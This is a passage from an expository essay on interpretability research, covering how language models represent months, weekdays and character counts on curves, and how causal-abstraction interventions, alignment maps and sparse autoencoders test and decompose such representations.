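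Lin and Kriegeskorte tested whether such summaries could identify the same visual area in another person's brain scans, or the same layer in another copy of a neural network trained from a different random start. The topological versions did about as well as the full matrix. Recognising a region or layer therefore doesn't require exact distances between very similar or very different stimuli, though the brain or network may still use them. In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandait and Gerken (2026) also compare networks at several scales, using random walks of different lengths among the states.

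### Gaps, noise and a ring nobody uses

A researcher who claims that a network's states match the months topologically should decide in advance which months count as neighbours. The states should then form one loop that lasts longer than any in shuffled data, with the months in calendar order around it, although a result that meets these conditions can still be misleading.

Sampling is one source of error. If November and December are missing from the ring, October and January join only at a scale of 1.41. The loop's lifetime falls from 1.21 to 0.32, and the data don't show whether the points come from a ring with a gap or an open curve whose ends are close together. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) draws 64 overlapping samples of 160 states from each set of 250 to reduce dependence on particular points. It counts pieces and loops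 but not voids, so it could not distinguish a torus from a figure of eight.

The gaps between weekdays seem to be real. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 remain separate up to a scale of 0.87, and their loop then lasts until 1.95. Both features are long-lived, so the barcode fits seven distinct states and a ring equally well. Gupta and colleagues looked for inputs that would fill the spaces between the days. Stating a clock time moved a day's state by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, about as far as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart.

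Prompts that were evenly divided between two days didn't produce states in the gap between those days either. The states stayed near one day or the other but moved 21% to 27% closer to the centre of the ring. In 32,799 excerpts from web pages, the states for each day were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from the surrounding text, which shifted all seven days together. Once the researchers removed that shift, the states formed seven clusters.

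Noise can hide a ring, especially in many dimensions. Suppose the circle of months lies in a space with 50 axes, each with random noise of standard deviation 0.25. The noise adds about 2 × 50 × 0.25² = 6.25 to every squared distance. The distance between neighbouring months typically grows from 0.52 to 2.55, and the distance between opposite months from 2 to 3.20. Opposite months were almost four times as far apart as neighbours, but are now only about 25% farther apart. Damrich and colleagues found that ordinary persistent homology can miss the circle in such conditions. They had more success after linking each point to its nearest neighbours and measuring the distance between two points by how long a random walk along the links takes to go from one to the other and back. A single false link across the circle creates a short cut, but it has little effect on the average walk.

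Averaging many prompts for each month also reduces noise, but it leaves only twelve points and hides whatever lies between them.

The choice of distance affects the barcode even without noise. Squashing a shape leaves its topology unchanged but can change the barcode computed from a limited sample. If we squash the ring of months to a tenth of its height, opposite sides join before many neighbours do, and no loop lasts longer than about 0.03. Yet dividing one unit's activation by ten doesn't change the network's output if the next layer multiplies it by ten. Gardner and colleagues dealt with differences in scale by standardising each cell's firing rate, which is sensible but still a choice of distance. Persistent homology therefore doesn't provide the complete freedom from coordinates that made topology attractive.

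A model can also have a genuine ring in its activations without using it for the calculation it seems suited for. Llama-3.1-8B has a circle of months but adds month numbers in the ordinary way. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found the circle at the month's name in the question throughout the layers. But the model combines the month with the number of steps at the end of the question, around layer 18, and the researchers couldn't reliably find a circle there until layers 22 to 25. They searched only the five directions with the most variation, so they could have missed a fainter circle. Still, a circle that appears after the sum is complete can't have produced the sum, though the model may use the circle to turn the sum back into the name of a month.

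## Functional isomorphism and tests by intervention

Researchers can find the months arranged in a ring in a network's activations without knowing what the network does with the ring. To find out, they change the activations during a run and check whether the answer changes as a hypothesis predicts. Most of these experiments are based on the theory of causal abstraction, the closest technical counterpart of Lehar's functional isomorphism.

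Causal abstraction compares a network with an algorithm that it might implement. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe the aim as finding an intelligible algorithm that simplifies the network's low-level details faithfully. Let h be a state of the network, and let τ translate states into values of the algorithm's variables. If N is a step of the network's computation and A is the corresponding step of the algorithm, then for every h,

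τ(N(h)) = A(τ(h)).

Running the network and then translating must give the same values as translating and then running the algorithm. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call such a map "consistent". This condition has the same form as f(T(x)) = S(f(x)), which the scrambled board satisfied for a block sliding backwards.

Lehar compares a representation with the world, whereas causal abstraction compares a network with an algorithm, and the algorithm may not match the world. For example, a network could perfectly implement a rule for adding months that doesn't return to January after December, but its results wouldn't always match the calendar.

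Causal abstraction also requires only a homomorphism. Many states can translate into the same values, since a state usually contains details that the algorithm doesn't use, such as the wording of the question. But causal abstraction is stricter than Lehar's equation in that the match must also hold when researchers force a variable to take a value it wouldn't otherwise have. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that any algorithm can be written in the required form, and that researchers who study large models aim for an approximate match.

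### Swapping a month

The standard experiment is an interchange intervention. Suppose a model answers "three months after November" with "February". One hypothesis is that it numbers the months from 1 (January) to 12 (December), adds the step to the starting month, and subtracts 12 if the total is more than 12. This algorithm's variables are the starting month (11), the step (3) and the total (14).

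To test whether some part of a layer's state holds the starting month, a researcher does the following:

1. Run the model on "three months after November" and record the layer's state.
2. Run it on "five months after April" and record the state again.
3. Run the November question once more, but overwrite the chosen part of the state with its values from the April question. Let the later layers finish the computation.
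4. Make the same replacement in the algorithm and compare the two answers.

The algorithm now has a starting month of 4 and a step of 3, so it predicts July, which is not the correct answer to either original question. The model would still answer February if the overwritten part had no effect, and September if that part contained the whole April question.

Copying the step instead gives 11 + 5 = 16, which is April. Copying the total gives 9, which is September. That last test is less informative, because copying the entire state would give the same result.

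Researchers repeat the experiment on many pairs of questions and measure interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of cases in which the model gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. This score should be compared with the score from swapping a part that has no effect. With random pairs, that baseline is about 8%, because the two questions have the same starting month one time in twelve. For a variable with two equally common values, the baseline can be 50%.

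### Finding the part to copy

The starting month might not have its own units. An alignment map φ therefore converts the layer's activations h into the same number of new coordinates, z = φ(h), with a separate block for each variable. Another block holds activity that does not affect behaviour (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, 2025). The map must be invertible so that the researcher can swap one block and convert the result back into activations.

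A rotation is the usual choice. In a two-unit layer, suppose the direction (0.6, 0.8) carries the variable and the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) carries everything else. The state (3, 1) from the first question then has the coordinates 2.6 and −1.8, and the state (1, 5) from the second has 4.6 and 2.2. Replacing the first state's 2.6 with 4.6 gives the coordinates 4.6 and −1.8, which convert back to the activations (4.2, 2.6), so replacing one variable changes both units.

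*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which finds such a rotation automatically. It makes many swaps, measures how far the model's outputs are from the algorithm's predictions, and adjusts the rotation to reduce the error while keeping the network's weights fixed. Researchers originally had to try different block sizes by hand, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) made the size part of the search.

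The original experiments found perfect alignments for two yes-or-no variables: whether two inputs were equal, and whether one word entailed another, as "poodle" entails "dog". But the states that carried entailment could be divided into parts that identified the individual words. A perfect score for a variable therefore doesn't show that the network stores only that variable.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues used the method on Llama-3.1-8B in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They could swap the starting month with nearly 100% accuracy by changing eight dimensions at the last token of the question, just before the main block of units in layer 18. Just after that block, accuracy for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, while swaps of the answer reached 100%. The model had evidently combined the starting month and the step within that block.

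### Moving the month around its circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) intervened directly on circular representations. They first searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite each state as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary. In both models, they found weekdays and months each arranged in a circle in calendar order.

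They then asked models to complete sentences such as "Four months from January is". The sentences paired every weekday with steps of one to seven days, and every month with steps of one to twelve months.

| Model | Weekday questions correct | Month questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 had the circles but could hardly answer the questions, so having a circle isn't enough to calculate with it.

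For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues took the five directions in which the states at the month's name varied most, and fitted a map from them to a perfect circle. To change January to April, they moved the state to April's point on the circle and replaced the rest of the state with its average over all questions, so that other traces of January couldn't interfere. The new point comes from a perfect circle rather than a second run, so this isn't quite an interchange intervention.

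They measured the effect in logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. In early layers, moving the point worked almost as well as replacing the whole layer's state. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new weekday answer scored 2.58 logits higher than the old one on average, which corresponds to about 13 times the probability. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day or month to the end of the question.

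In another test on Mistral, they placed the weekday state at many positions inside and outside the circle, using 100 angles and radii from 0 to twice the normal size. The pattern of answers indicated that the angle encodes the day. The position on the circle therefore determines which day or month the model starts from. But the interventions change only the starting point, and the model still does the addition, so they don't show that it adds by moving around the circle.

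Engels and colleagues also found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" shifted the state for Monday towards a neighbouring day, suggesting that the circle might represent time continuously. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday halfway to its neighbour on the circle changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large change in a direction off the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. This indicates that the model represents the time of day, but predicts the hour from a part of its state that lies outside the circle.

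### Counting the characters in a line

Line breaking offers a clearer case of a model calculating with a curve. Many documents break lines at a fixed width, so a model that predicts such text has to know when the next word no longer fits, but it receives tokens without their character counts. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They rewrapped prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model put the breaks in the right places.

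In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the line has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should break the line. If the next word were "tin", it would fit.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the early activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. The activations for the limit, which the model computes from earlier lines, lie on a similar curve. Some attention heads, which are copies of the attention operation with separate weights, rotate one curve relative to the other. A head then attends strongly to the previous line break when the count is slightly below the limit.

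To see why a curve helps, consider a simplified version in which each character advances the count by 2 degrees around a circle and the head turns the count a further 10 degrees. For a count i and a limit k, the dot product is then cos[2°(k − i − 5)]. It reaches its maximum of 1 when five characters remain, whatever the limit, and is −0.64 when 70 remain. If the model stored plain numbers and multiplied them, a line with 45 of 50 characters would give 2,250 and one with 80 of 150 would give 12,000, so the product wouldn't indicate that the first line was nearly full.

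One head isn't precise enough on its own. The first gives similar outputs when 5 and 17 characters remain, but other heads use different offsets, and together they distinguish all the relevant values. Later layers represent the remaining space and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real data, a randomly chosen position with a line break scored higher using this boundary than one without a break 91% of the time.

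The researchers tested the account by intervening on the model's activations. Removing the dimensions that represent the character count made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also replaced the average state for 42 characters with the average for other counts, at the last two tokens and in three early layers. Changing only the count's six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

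The researchers also used the account to predict a kind of visual illusion. In records of changes to computer code, the symbols "@@" can mark a new place to start counting, and some of the counting heads attend to them. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminium example without changing the line's length, those heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the break properly. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. The most disruptive were mainly strings common in code, and these also tended to draw the heads' attention away.

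This is the strongest evidence in these studies for a functional match in Lehar's sense. Rotating the state corresponds to shifting a count, and the model uses the result to decide whether a word fits. The explanation isn't complete, though. For example, Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the model combines the different lengths of earlier lines into one estimate of the limit.

### Curved paths and straight lines

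If the states for months lie on a ring, the straight line from January to July passes through the middle, where no month's state lies. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested whether this matters. They gave Llama-3.1-8B simple addition questions about weekdays, months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. For each correct answer, they averaged the states at layer 28 and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They drew a second curve through the model's average output probabilities.

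They then moved the state from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the first curve or in a straight line, and measured how far the outputs were from the second curve. They defined the distance between two sets of probabilities p and q as −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero when the two are identical. The table gives the total distance from the second curve along each path, and how well distances between states predicted distances between outputs before any intervention.

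| Task | Correlation of distances, along curve | Correlation of distances, straight | Straying of outputs, along curve | Straying of outputs, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Along the curve, probability moved smoothly from each answer to the next. On the straight path, it jumped between answers that weren't neighbours, and near the middle, unrelated words together sometimes had more probability than any single answer. On average, the outputs strayed 2.8 times as far on the straight path as on the curve.

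Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, choosing a natural path through the outputs and searching for activation states that would produce it. For months, the resulting path through activation space fitted the original curve with an R² of 0.75, compared with 0.32 for a straight line. For ages, the values were 0.47 and 0.24.

The same contrast appeared in a small network that predicts frames of a video game in which a car drives out of a valley. Moving the state along its curve made the predicted car travel smoothly up the hill. On the straight path, the car blurred and then reappeared at the end.

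The results are good evidence that the curve matches the model's outputs, but layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer model. The researchers had also grouped the states by the correct answer, so moving along the curve changes an answer the model has already computed. Gupta and colleagues repeated the weekday experiment at layer 2, where the output barely changed near each day and changed abruptly between days. The smooth transitions at layer 28 therefore don't show that the model treats weekdays as continuous in its earlier computation.

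Some of this step-like behaviour comes from the vocabulary, which has a word for each weekday and none for points in between. When Gupta and colleagues excluded the weekday names from the outputs, the sevenfold pattern weakened but didn't disappear.

### Mapping any network to any algorithm

The rotations in distributed alignment search are linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require that. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit the test becomes empty. If researchers may use any invertible alignment map, they can map any network that solves a task to any algorithm that solves it, and every interchange intervention will come out as the algorithm predicts. The proof makes five assumptions:

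- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different states at every layer.
- At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the correct answers.

Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if the activations are exact real numbers. A network that meets all five assumptions can still compute in a completely different way from the algorithm.

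A network that answers the 144 questions about months from a stored table never adds anything, but an unrestricted alignment map can still make its answers under intervention match the addition algorithm. Each question has its own state, so the map can relabel each state with the starting month and the number of months to add. The state for "three months after November" becomes (11, 3), and the state for "five months after April" becomes (4, 5). Replacing the 11 in the first pair with the 4 from the second gives (4, 3), which the inverse map converts into the network's state for "three months after April". The network then looks up that question and answers July, as the addition algorithm predicts. The same holds for all 20,736 ordered pairs of questions.

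Swapping the total requires another step. Suppose the leftover coordinates still identify the November question, but the total is now 9, from the April question. No real question has this combination, so the map can assign it to a state that the network never normally enters. By the third assumption, some state leads to September, and the map can use one like it. There are countably many combinations but uncountably many states, so each combination can have its own state. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer, using the leftover coordinates to preserve what the algorithm has computed so far.

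Such maps also exist in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible alignment maps on Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from throughout training. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded whether the two names appeared in the same order both times or were reversed the second time.

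The maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on models of every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters, even when the models were untrained and had random weights. The untrained models couldn't do the task, so they don't meet the theorem's last assumption. The maps were neural networks trained on the algorithm's answers, and they most likely reached this accuracy by learning the task themselves.

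Training made simpler maps sufficient. The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers was nearly perfect before, during and after that point. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and a linear map was close to perfect only in the fully trained model. This suggests that training puts the variable into a form that is easier to read, even though the accuracy of the most flexible map doesn't reveal the change.

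The theorem extends the older objection that any set of states can have any structure. Putnam relabelled the states that a system happens to pass through. Requiring the right response to interventions also tests states that wouldn't otherwise have occurred, but this answers Putnam only if the alignment map is restricted. With an unrestricted map, the researcher can also choose which physical change counts as replacing the starting month, so the relabelling works again.

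### Restricting the alignment map

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps. A rotation can't give each state its own label, so the construction in the proof no longer works. Linear maps can still capture rings and other curves, because a block can have several dimensions. A ring fits in a two-dimensional block, and the curve of character counts fits in a six-dimensional one.

However, some plausible codes need more than a rotation to separate their variables. Gupta and colleagues found that uncertainty between two weekdays moves a state towards the centre of the ring. If the angle represents the day and the distance from the centre represents certainty, no rotation of the plane gives the two variables separate coordinates. Polar coordinates separate them, but the conversion is non-linear. A researcher who used only rotations couldn't swap the day without also affecting the certainty.

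Linear maps can also overfit. A rotation of 4,096 units has more than eight million adjustable numbers. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so the maps may have learned part of the task themselves. Researchers can check for this by running the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If a map works equally well on both copies, its success is not evidence of what training produced.

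One could penalise complex maps instead of forbidding them. A one-layer map that scores 95% might then be preferable to an eight-layer map that scores 100%. But nobody has found a principled way to weigh complexity against accuracy. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers had the same argument about probes and never settled it. They lean towards a linear code in Pythia, because the linear map's score follows the model's performance, but they say they can't justify this formally.

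Testing on new inputs is more promising. The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues trained maps on some names and tested them on others, accuracy was low, although the maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names. The value of the test therefore depends on how different the new inputs are from the training inputs.

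In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht and colleagues used a harder version of this test. They trained probes only on sums such as 8 + 5, then used them to change the total in questions about months. For "four months after March", changing the total from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June, and such interventions generally had the predicted effect. The probes can't have done this by memorising questions, because they had never been trained on months. However, the researchers had to make the change ten times its normal strength, which suggests these features alone don't fully control the answer.

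An intervention may also put the network in a state it could not normally enter. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 lists of random numbers with a standard deviation of 100 and a mean between 300 and 700. The model learned to predict numbers with the same distribution, and its states for different means lay along a curve. Moving the state in a straight line from 300 towards 700 produced a mean of 500 on the way, but the predicted numbers were much too spread out. Moving it along the curve kept the standard deviation closer to 100.

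Requiring natural states would block the part of the proof that sends impossible combinations to unused states. It wouldn't block the relabelled table of months, because every swap in that table produces the state that naturally occurs for another question. The map therefore has to be restricted as well. Requiring natural states is also hard to apply, since nobody has a reliable test for them. Gupta and colleagues used the fact that networks tend to be less sensitive to small changes around states that normally occur, but they caution that low sensitivity may not always identify such states.

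### Several algorithms for one network

Even restricted maps may not single out one algorithm. Méloux and colleagues trained networks on logical functions, keeping them small enough to check nearly every possible explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm for this checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another checks separately for the first input without the second and the second without the first. The two algorithms always give the same answer but have different intermediate variables.

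The maps in this experiment were simple, assigning ranges of activation in chosen units to "true" or "false". Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms and found 159 ways to place them in the network with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. Among many such networks, fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect placement. The median number of perfect placements rose from 8 in the smallest networks to 3,700 in the largest, which had only five units in each hidden layer.

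The opposite approach is to find a part of the network that does the whole job and then interpret its units. In the same "exclusive or" network, 85 parts each did the whole job perfectly on their own, and each had about 536 interpretations on average.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because several can be equally simple, and one extra unit is a poor reason to reject a different algorithm. Training the network on up to four functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding more functions didn't reduce it further. Larger models do many things with the same units, so they may be less ambiguous than these toy networks, but this hasn't been shown. Méloux and colleagues also point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation.

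To show what operation a network performs, a researcher has to choose between rival explanations, and the best way is to find a swap of activations for which they predict different results. For example, "three months after November" and "one month after January" both lead to February. If a model moves around a ring of twelve months, the two questions should leave it in the same place. If it instead adds the month numbers, it should get 14 for the first question and 2 for the second. A researcher can test this by copying the state that holds the result into a sum such as 20 + 30 and seeing which number the model writes.

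Feucht and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B. After they copied the state from a question about months, the model wrote the predicted total in over 60% of cases, including some where it wrote the total plus 100. The copied state never made the name of a month more likely. Even for questions the model had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October" (total 30), the copied state produced the correct total 63% of the time. In the other direction, copying the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months produced February about as reliably as the model normally answers such questions. These results are strong evidence against the model moving around a ring of twelve, although other algorithms that compute the same totals could also produce them.

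## Claims that a feature is localised or distributed

Interpretability researchers often claim that a unit or a direction in activation space is a feature, or that a manifold (a curve or surface in that space) carries a family of features. These claims are weaker than the claim that a network implements a whole algorithm.

Isomorphism is a useful standard only for families of values, because a single feature has almost no structure for a network to preserve. Suppose a unit has a high activation when a text mentions rain and a low one when it doesn't. The feature has two values, present and absent, and their only relation is that they differ. Any two distinct activations have the same relation, so the match is guaranteed and uninformative. If the activation also rises with the heaviness of the rain, there is an order to preserve, but heaviness is already a family of values.

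The philosopher Fintan Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, calls a representation "nominal" if no meaningful structural relationship holds between the system of internal states and what they represent. Some ways of turning text into tokens are nominal. Token 4,000 in a model's vocabulary might be "March" and token 4,001 a fragment of a chemical name. In an analogue representation, relations between states mirror relations in the world. Mallory counts it as structural only if the network has an operation that uses those relations. He thinks attention heads provide one because they compute dot products between states.

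A code with twelve units, one for each month, is nominal because it doesn't represent which months are adjacent. Noise in such a code is as likely to turn March into September as into April. If the code instead places the months in calendar order on a ring, a small error usually gives a neighbouring month.

Mallory first defined analogue and structural representation using a partial form of isomorphism, but now prefers homomorphism because he sees no reason to forbid redundancy. For example, in a network with 24 units, two for each month, the map from units to months is not one-to-one, but the months are still localised.

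### A cell for every grandmother

The usual caricature of a localised code is the grandmother cell, a neuron that fires only when a person sees their grandmother. Lehar thinks that treating vision as a hierarchy of feature detectors leads to something like grandmother cells, and he doubts that a list of detected features could guide practical action.

Lehar also objects that this approach needs too many detectors. A model by Stephen Grossberg and Ennio Mingolla uses cells with elongated receptive fields to continue a contour across a gap. But people also see illusory corners, so the model would need corner detectors at every position and orientation, and others for T, V, Y and X junctions. With 100 by 100 positions and 36 orientations, the four kinds of junction would take 1.44 million detectors, even if the edges in each kind always met at the same angles. Lehar calls the three-dimensional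 version "too implausible to contemplate", even for simple contours.

This objection applies to giving every combination its own detector, not to localised codes in general. Lehar's own volumetric model localises the colour at each point of perceived space. A space of 100 by 100 by 100 points needs a million elements, and representing new kinds of shape requires no more. A convolutional network also needs fewer separate filters because it reuses each one across positions, though it still computes an activation for each position.

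A network can also avoid needing a unit for every combination of properties by coding each property separately. Representing fifty shapes in twenty colours takes 1,000 units with one for each combination, but only 70 with separate units for shapes and colours. With separate units, however, a red square beside a blue circle activates the same four units as a blue square beside a red circle, so the network needs another way to record which colour belongs to which shape.

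The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers defended localised codes in 2009. By then, researchers had recorded from very selective neurons in people with epilepsy, including one that responded to photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to very few of the other pictures shown. Bowers argued that localist models explain such recordings better than the distributed representations that connectionist networks often learn. He also thought that neuroscientists misunderstood localist models. In many of these models, the unit for a word responds weakly to similar words but still represents only one. Several cells can also represent the same thing, so losing one cell need not erase the representation.

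James McClelland, who co-wrote the classic definitions of local and distributed representation, and David Plaut replied in 2010 that Bowers had considered too narrow a range of distributed representations, and that localists have trouble specifying which entities get their own units. For example, someone who owns a poodle might need a unit for dogs, one for poodles and one for that particular poodle, and perhaps another for the poodle when wet.

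The recordings support Bowers less than they seem to. An experimenter can show a patient only about a hundred pictures, so a neuron that responds to one of them might respond to 1% of everything the person can recognise, which could be hundreds of things. In 2006, Stephen Waydo and colleagues estimated from such recordings that a typical cell in this part of the brain responds to 50 to 150 things. By the definition of a distributed representation, these cells would be part of a sparse distributed code.

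Researchers can settle this more easily for artificial networks, because they can record a unit's activation on millions of inputs. But they still face Plaut and McClelland's question of which entities to count.

### Rotating the axes

Whether a code is localised can also depend on a choice of coordinates that doesn't affect the network's output. Suppose a layer has two units. The first unit's activation, a, is 1 if a text mentions rain and 0 otherwise. The second unit's activation, b, is 1 if the text mentions wind and 0 otherwise. The next layer outputs a and b. Each feature has its own unit, so the code is localised.

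Now rotate the activations by 45 degrees. The new activations are

u₁ = (a − b)/√2 and u₂ = (a + b)/√2.

To compensate, the next layer rotates them back:

rain = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and wind = (u₂ − u₁)/√2.

Each feature now affects both units, so the code is distributed, but the outputs are the same. The distance between any two states is also unchanged, so the topology is the same. Any operation S on the original states has a counterpart on the rotated ones, which is to rotate back, apply S and rotate again, so a functional isomorphism still holds.

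A ReLU inserted between the two layers sets negative activations to zero. It has no effect on the original code, which has no negative activations. The table shows its effect on the rotated code.

| Text mentions | Original state | Rotated state | Rotated state after ReLU | Output (rain, wind) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Rain | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 0) |
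| Wind | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0.71) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Both | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (0, 1.41) | (1, 1) |

A text that mentions only wind now produces half a signal for each feature. No other choice of weights in the next layer would fix this. To output no rain for the state (0, 0.71), the next layer has to give the second unit zero weight, but then it also outputs no rain for (0, 1.41), which represents both rain and wind. A more complicated readout could tell the four states apart, since they remain different points.

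The equivalence breaks because a ReLU acts on each unit separately. Reordering the units or multiplying an activation by a positive number is still harmless, but most rotations are not. Such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that its computation gives the axes of the individual units a special role.

Barez and colleagues explain that a transformer contains both kinds of space. Its multilayer perceptron blocks apply a nonlinear function to each unit, so their hidden layers have privileged axes. The residual stream, a running total to which every block adds its output, has no such function, and rotating it preserves the computation if everything that reads from or writes to it is rotated too. Training may still favour some axes. In 2023, Nelson Elhage, Robert Lasenby and Christopher Olah reported that real residual streams have unusually large activations along individual axes, and traced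 this mainly to Adam, the usual training algorithm.

The claim "this unit is the feature" therefore means different things in a perceptron's hidden layer and in the residual stream. In the hidden layer, it concerns axes that the network uses, so it can be simply true or false. In the residual stream, rotating the coordinates could make it true or false. A privileged basis makes the network more likely to treat the axes differently from other directions, but it doesn't guarantee one feature per unit.

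### More features than units

By 2022, the leading explanation of polysemantic units was superposition, the hypothesis that networks encode more features than they have dimensions. The simplest example encodes three features in two units, using directions 120 degrees apart. The next layer takes the dot product of the state with each direction and applies a ReLU. If only the first feature is present, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0 after the ReLU, so all three values are correct. If the first two features are present together, the result is 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so each seems half as strong as it is. The scheme therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together.

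A space with thousands of dimensions can hold many more directions with much less interference, because the directions can be nearly perpendicular to one another. But they can't all line up with individual units, so most units have to contribute to several features.

Polysemantic units are only weak evidence for superposition. The rotated code for rain and wind has polysemantic units even though it represents only two features in two dimensions. Barez and colleagues regard superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and they cite a 2024 study by Victor Lecomte and colleagues, which found that polysemanticity can arise even when a network has enough units for all its features.

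If the hypothesis is true, researchers need to find the directions without knowing the features in advance. The sparse autoencoders that became popular in 2023 and 2024 try to do this. An encoder turns an activation vector h into a longer list of numbers z, called latents, and a decoder D multiplies each latent by its own direction and adds up the results. Training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the error in reconstructing h. The second adds up the sizes of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets its weight. The decoder's directions usually have a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the second term by shrinking every latent and lengthening every direction, without making the code any sparser. By mid-2024, researchers were applying this method to models with billions of parameters.

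An autoencoder turns a distributed code into a localised one by giving it new axes. If a latent is active only for rain, then rain is localised in the autoencoder's dictionary, but it may still be distributed across the network's neurons. The autoencoder's latents have a privileged basis because its encoder applies a ReLU or a similar function to each one, but the original network doesn't compute with them.

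The dictionary also depends on the researcher's choices. A larger autoencoder may split one latent into several more specific ones, and nothing in the method determines which version is right. This feature splitting raises Plaut and McClelland's question about entities again. Williams and colleagues argue that it is a problem only if we assume that a network has a single true decomposition. Biologists explain organisms in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to know, and interpretability researchers could do the same. A claim about "the" rain feature should therefore state its level of detail. Not every decomposition is acceptable, though, since some support much better predictions and interventions than others.

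### Cutting up a curve

Sparse autoencoders decompose activations into separate directions, so they have trouble with features that form a continuous family. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small autoencoders on points from a perfect circle. Two dimensions are enough to describe these points, but the autoencoders used every available latent, up to dozens, with each active on its own arc, a pattern called tiling.

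The penalty on the latents explains why. Suppose an autoencoder reconstructs every point exactly, using the two nearest of its directions. With four directions, a point halfway between two of them requires 0.71 of each, a total of 1.41, while a point on a direction requires only 1. The average total over the circle is 1.27. It falls to 1.05 with eight directions and 1.006 with 24, so each extra latent reduces the average by less than the one before.

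Michaud and colleagues worried that large autoencoders might use many latents to tile the manifolds of common features instead of representing rare features. They modelled training as a choice of how to allocate latents among features. If the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the error on a manifold with n latents falls as n^−β, then most latents in a large autoencoder tile common manifolds when β is smaller than α. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and the others were either present or absent. With β much smaller than α, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features and used about 97 million latents on the single manifold.

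They don't know whether real autoencoders behave this way. When they trained small ones on points whose distance from the centre also varied, the autoencoders did not tile, and extra latents soon stopped helping. Distance from the centre can also vary in real families, as it does in the weekday ring when a model is uncertain between two days.

Two studies of language models found tiling of varying quality. Bassi and Tomar used ready-made autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each ordered quantity, they took the 20 latents whose average activation varied most with its value, and called a latent selective if its peak activation was more than three times its mean. For bracket depth, up to 15 of the 20 were selective. One latent in Gemma-2-2B responded sharply to depth zero, another rose steadily with depth, and others peaked at particular depths. This is some evidence that the model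 does more than separate depth zero from the other depths, a question the average activations alone left open.

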